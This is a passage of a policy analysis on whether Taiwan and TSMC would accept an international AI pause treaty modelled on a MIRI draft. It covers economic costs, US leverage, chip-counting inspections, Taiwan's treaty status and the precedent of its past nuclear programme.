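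The obvious reason is the economic cost. By the earlier estimate, ending TSMC's sales of AI chips would directly cut Taiwan's GDP by about 3% to 6%. A state fund owns about 6% of TSMC, and the company makes up more than a third of the value of Taiwan's stock market, so the government and ordinary savers would both lose money.

The MIRI draft would also restrict TSMC's research. Its Article VIII covers research on making AI-relevant chips and designing better ones, and Scher and colleagues would have the coalition's technical body decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. TSMC develops each new manufacturing process for both phone processors and AI chips, so a ban could stop work on the next process altogether.

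A research ban would affect TSMC more than its rivals if the rules let them catch up. The draft restricts "advancements" in fabrication but does not say whether China's SMIC would break the rule by learning to make chips that TSMC already makes. If that is allowed, TSMC would have to stop advancing while SMIC, Intel and Samsung caught up. Taiwan's N-2 rule, which keeps plants abroad two generations behind, would also become hard to sustain, because without new generations in Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona plants could never advance under the rule.

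Taiwan could lose its whole advanced chip industry if it left the agreement. Article XV lets a member withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the member must first remove its large AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. The United States might ignore such a demand, but Taiwan could not if Washington and Beijing agreed to enforce it.

### Why Taiwan might agree

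Taiwan would share in whatever protection a pause gave against dangerous AI, and it has an unusually direct interest in protection against cyberattacks. Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.4 million attacks a day on government networks in 2024, most by Chinese forces. A verified limit on more capable models would slow improvements in the attackers' tools, but also in those of Taiwan's defenders.

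A trusted pause could also reduce Beijing's motive to cut off American AI. Taiwan's leaders may put little weight on this, because they would have to believe that China both feared American AI enough to attack and trusted the inspections enough to stop worrying.

Taipei's most practical reason to agree to a pause would be to influence the terms of one it could not prevent. If Washington and Beijing had already decided on a pause, an early offer to cooperate could win Taiwan American weapons, protection for its trade secrets and time for TSMC to adjust. If Taiwan held out, the two governments might settle those questions without it.

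### Could Taiwan refuse?

Whether a pause needs Taiwan's consent depends on what the agreement restricts.

| Part of a pause | What Taiwan would have to do | Could the United States and China manage without its consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Monitor its own large data centres | Largely, since most frontier training happens elsewhere |
| Ban on buying new AI chips | Nothing | Yes, by ordering their own companies not to buy |
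| Halt to AI chip production | Stop making certain designs | Mostly, because American companies place most of the orders |
| Tracking each chip from the fab | Admit inspectors and share production records | Only in part |

Washington's simplest source of pressure is its control over TSMC's customers. North American and mainland Chinese companies together provide more than four-fifths of TSMC's revenue, and a joint ban on buying AI chips would cover all of them. If Taiwan refused to stop making AI processors, an American order to Nvidia and Google, which own most of the designs, would end the business.

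American equipment gives Washington a second, much more destructive way to put pressure on Taiwan. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that every advanced fab needs, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts. Cutting off parts and servicing would eventually halt TSMC's production, including the processors used in American phones, computers and weapons. A threat to withhold licences for new machines would be more credible, because existing production could continue. The MIRI draft would apply a presumption of denial to sales of such equipment to non-members, so Taiwan would need some recognised status to keep expanding its fabs.

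A US threat to withhold arms sales would probably put more pressure on Taiwan's government than on TSMC, because Taiwan has no other large supplier of advanced weapons. But Washington wants Taiwan to be able to defend itself, and members of Congress from both parties would object to the threat.

Taiwan's past behaviour suggests that it would comply with a pause. In May 2020 the United States barred foreign fabs that used American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence. TSMC immediately stopped taking orders from Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019, and stopped shipping to it that September. Taiwan also joined the sanctions on Russia in 2022. Its controls on sensitive exports largely follow international lists, although it does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main group of countries that draws up such lists.

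Losing Huawei as a customer cost TSMC little, because other customers wanted the capacity. Its revenue grew by 31% in dollar terms in 2020. A pause would leave TSMC without enough replacement orders, so Taiwan's government would face more pressure at home to object.

The formal steps could also take time. Taipei would probably need new laws to admit foreign inspectors to private factories, and the opposition-controlled legislature has still not approved the trade deal. Delay is therefore a more realistic form of resistance than outright refusal. Taiwan could accept a pause in principle and then argue for years over which inspectors may enter which buildings.

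### What inspectors would need

Taiwan's bargaining power comes mainly from the difficulty of finding AI chips after they leave its factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory, then use further visits and cameras to check that they stayed where their owners said they were. These inspections could begin without new technology.

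Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is tracked into a monitored facility, governments only have to search for hidden chips once, at the start of the agreement. If some new chips are missed, governments have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six include some form of production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip fabs. The two leave aside legal and sovereignty problems, which are the ones that Taiwan raises.

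The technical side of a pause in Taiwan looks manageable. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the 5 nm family of processes that makes most AI chips. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone processors because they have stacks of high-bandwidth memory and circuits for the arithmetic that AI models use.

Inspectors could use the memory to check the number of processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. If a processor uses eight stacks, then

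processors expected = (stacks delivered − stacks in storage − stacks scrapped) ÷ 8

Suppose packaging plants in Taiwan receive 8.4 million stacks in a year, have 300,000 left in storage and scrap 100,000. They should have produced one million processors. If inspectors can find only 950,000, then 50,000 are missing.

A 5% error that missed 50,000 processors would be serious. If each had the computing power of 2.3 Nvidia H100s, roughly the figure for Nvidia's B200, together they would equal 115,000 H100s. The smallest training run banned by the draft would take 16 H100s two years. If the missing processors worked together as efficiently as those 16, they could finish it in about two and a half hours. Counting would therefore have to be very accurate, which would require the cooperation of TSMC's staff.

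Accurate counting at the fab would also expose TSMC's most valuable secret, its yield, because inspectors need it to work out how many good chips should come from a batch of wafers. Article X of the draft requires the technical body to give everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, so SMIC's home government would receive detailed information about how well TSMC's processes work.

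Inspectors could limit this problem by borrowing a method from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty let inspectors stay outside a former missile plant and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left. At a packaging plant, inspectors could count finished processors at the exit, while the scrap stayed in sealed containers. They would learn much less about the yield of each process, but they would also be less certain that no wafers had left the fab for secret packaging elsewhere.

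Washington and Beijing could do some of the chip counting without Taiwan. South Korea and the United States could report memory sales, and inspectors could count processors as they arrived at American and Chinese data centres. But chips could still be diverted between the fab and the data centre, as has already happened. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, despite the ban on supplying Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such chips through intermediaries. TSMC may not have known where they were going, so even a fully cooperative fab could not verify an agreement alone.

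### Taiwan's treaty status

Taiwan cannot join most treaties in the normal way. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and most international organisations followed. Beijing objects to any arrangement that treats Taiwan as a state.

Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the AI agreement and accept inspections. They describe Taiwan as outside the NPT, but the Republic of China signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in January 1970, before it lost its UN seat. When Beijing joined in 1992, it declared Taiwan's signature and ratification illegal and void. Taiwan says it still follows the treaty.

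Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the NPT, visit Taiwan under a separate 1971 agreement between the agency, Taipei and Washington. The United States supplied much of Taiwan's nuclear technology and fuel under an agreement that gave it the right to check how Taiwan used them. The 1971 agreement passed that work to the IAEA. The agency expelled Taiwan that December but kept inspecting. It treats its contacts with Taipei as non-governmental and lists the island in its reports as "Taiwan, China".

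In 1998 Taiwan also accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection measures, which cover undeclared sites. An agreement between the unofficial American and Taiwanese representative offices, in force since 2014, bars Taiwan from enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. Inspections have continued for more than fifty years even though Taiwan's status remains unsettled.

Fisheries agreements offer another model, which would give Taiwan more say. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, whose members include China and the United States, lets Taiwan participate as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan has agreed in writing to follow the commission's rules and takes part in its decisions. An AI agreement could create a similar category for places that make chips. In the chip industry, trade associations from China and Chinese Taipei already belong to the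 World Semiconductor Council.

However, Beijing can withdraw its tolerance. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, nearly all of that time under a KMT president. The invitations stopped after the DPP's Tsai Ing-wen took office. An AI agreement would need a written rule on Taiwan's status that applied whichever party governed in Taipei.

### How much authority would Beijing have?

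The nuclear arrangement works partly because it limits Beijing's involvement. The IAEA has a board of 35 countries and its own professional inspectors. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China. It can add members later and invite other participants to join debates without voting, but Taiwan would have no right to either.

China could not order a surprise inspection of a Taiwanese fab on its own, because the whole council must agree and the United States could refuse. But the draft also lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, and a plant needs that body's approval to make AI chips. On a plain reading, China could therefore stop AI chip production at a TSMC plant. The United States could do the same to Chinese fabs, which might restrain both governments, but Taiwan would have no veto.

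The draft also allows members to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including military strikes on AI hardware, against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence. It forbids members from using these actions as a pretext for taking territory, but Beijing could argue that the ban does not apply to Taiwan, which it already regards as Chinese territory. The council reviews each action afterwards, but if a finding of misuse needs consensus, China could block one against itself. A false claim about secret chips might therefore give a blockade some legal cover. Few governments would believe the claim, but it could make a reluctant one slower to help Taiwan.

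An American-led arrangement like the nuclear one would avoid much of this, but Beijing might reject it. In the nuclear case, the inspectors mainly wanted to know whether Taiwan was cheating. With AI chips, Beijing would worry more that Taiwan was secretly supplying the United States, and it would not accept Washington's own guarantee that this wasn't happening.

Inspectors from countries outside the rivalry, such as Switzerland or Singapore, could count the chips inside Taiwan's plants. Chinese inspectors could check the same chips when they reached American data centres, where the draft already gives them access. Beijing would get counts from both places, and Taiwan would not have to admit officials of a government that claims the island. Taiwan would still need a rule that inspectors report only quantities and serial numbers, which means rewriting the draft's promise of unfiltered information.

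### The nuclear weapons programme

Taiwan has given up a strategic technology under American pressure before. Chiang Kai-shek's government began working towards nuclear weapons after China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969 it bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that produced plutonium for India's 1974 test, and the reactor started up in 1973.

By 1976 IAEA inspectors and American intelligence had found signs that Taiwan was working on extracting plutonium. The Carter administration forced Taiwan to close the laboratory involved and temporarily shut down the reactor in 1977. Taiwan later resumed some of the research in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. Washington then pressed the new government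 to end the programme, and Taiwan shut the reactor permanently.

American pressure worked because Taiwan depended on the United States for more than diplomatic support. Nuclear plants provided about half of Taiwan's electricity in the mid-1980s, and Washington could have cut off their fuel. The United States was also Taiwan's main source of weapons.

Taiwan kept its fuel supply and its access to American arms, but it does not seem to have received a new security guarantee for either concession. Less than two years after the 1977 shutdown, the United States broke diplomatic relations and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taipei. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in response to that break, not as a reward for giving up plutonium. President George H. W. Bush sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, but he had other reasons, including China's purchase of Russian aircraft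 and jobs in Texas during an election year.

This history should make Taipei wary of trading something valuable for goodwill, but the comparison with chips is weak. The bomb programme was a secret expense that broke Taiwan's promises, while TSMC is a legal business that the economy depends on. Washington could end the bomb programme without hurting American companies, but a pause would hurt them. Taiwan was also a dictatorship when it made the first concession and only beginning to democratise when it made the second, so neither government had to win a vote on them. A pause would leave TSMC with most of its business, whereas the reactor had to close for good.

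### Has Taiwan been part of the US-China talks?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the public record doesn't show that they have discussed inspecting fabs. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither the visit nor the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen seems to have produced a limit on frontier training.

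A binding limit still looked distant that autumn. While Trump was rejecting Amodei's proposal, Xi used a summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

No public account seems to show the two sides trading concessions on Taiwan for concessions on AI. But the same leaders discussed both subjects at the same series of meetings, and Trump was already using the delayed arms package as leverage. They could link the two subjects without new negotiations. A channel for reporting incidents needs nothing from Taiwan, but Taipei would have a strong claim to be consulted if the dialogue moved on to counting chips.

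### What could win Taiwan's consent?

Continued production for permitted uses is the most credible offer to Taiwan, because American companies would want the chips. The MIRI draft already allows it. The draft's council may limit total annual production of AI chips, but only by consensus, so Washington could block a limit it disliked. The offer would be worth more to Taiwan if a plant could keep operating while the council argued over its inspections, because otherwise Beijing's veto could undo the offer.

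Taiwan would have reason to trust an offer of arms only if the arms arrived before it gave anything up. By the analyst Eric Gomez's count, Taiwan was waiting in 2025 for more than $20 billion of American weapons it had agreed to buy. Any newly promised weapons would join that backlog, but missiles already delivered would be hard to take back even if the agreement collapsed. Washington could tie each stage of access to Taiwan's fabs to an arms delivery, although Beijing might refuse to sign if the link were public.

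Firmer American assurances would be easier to give but also easier to break. In 1982 the Reagan administration gave Taipei six assurances, one of which was that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan. Trump's comment in 2026 that the arms package "depends on China" is hard to reconcile with that. A defence treaty would bind Washington more firmly, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and China would almost certainly abandon the pause. Washington could realistically state in public that the agreement did not change the Taiwan Relations Act. That statement would have some value because Congress could hold a president to it, but it would not guarantee that American forces would fight.

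Phasing in the pause would help TSMC, and others could easily accept it because inspectors would need time to prepare anyway. In the earlier central example, a strict pause would cost TSMC about $35 billion of revenue in its first year. If the limits tightened evenly over three years, the loss would grow by about $12 billion a year, and the company could cancel equipment orders and slow construction before it faced the full loss. But more chips would be made in the meantime. If computing power tripled each year, the 20 million H100-equivalents that exist now would grow to 60 million after one year of delay, and inspectors would have to find them all.

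A role in inspections could give Taiwan more lasting influence than a promise, because the agreement would need its help every day. Taiwanese officials could run the chip counts at packaging plants alongside inspectors from neutral countries, and Taiwan could train inspectors for fabs elsewhere. Beijing would object to anything that looked like official recognition, but it accepts Taiwan's participation in the fisheries commission under another name. Taiwan would also gain influence if it could suspend inspectors' access when China blockaded the island. A blockade would then threaten the pause, so Washington would have a reason to insist on this rule.
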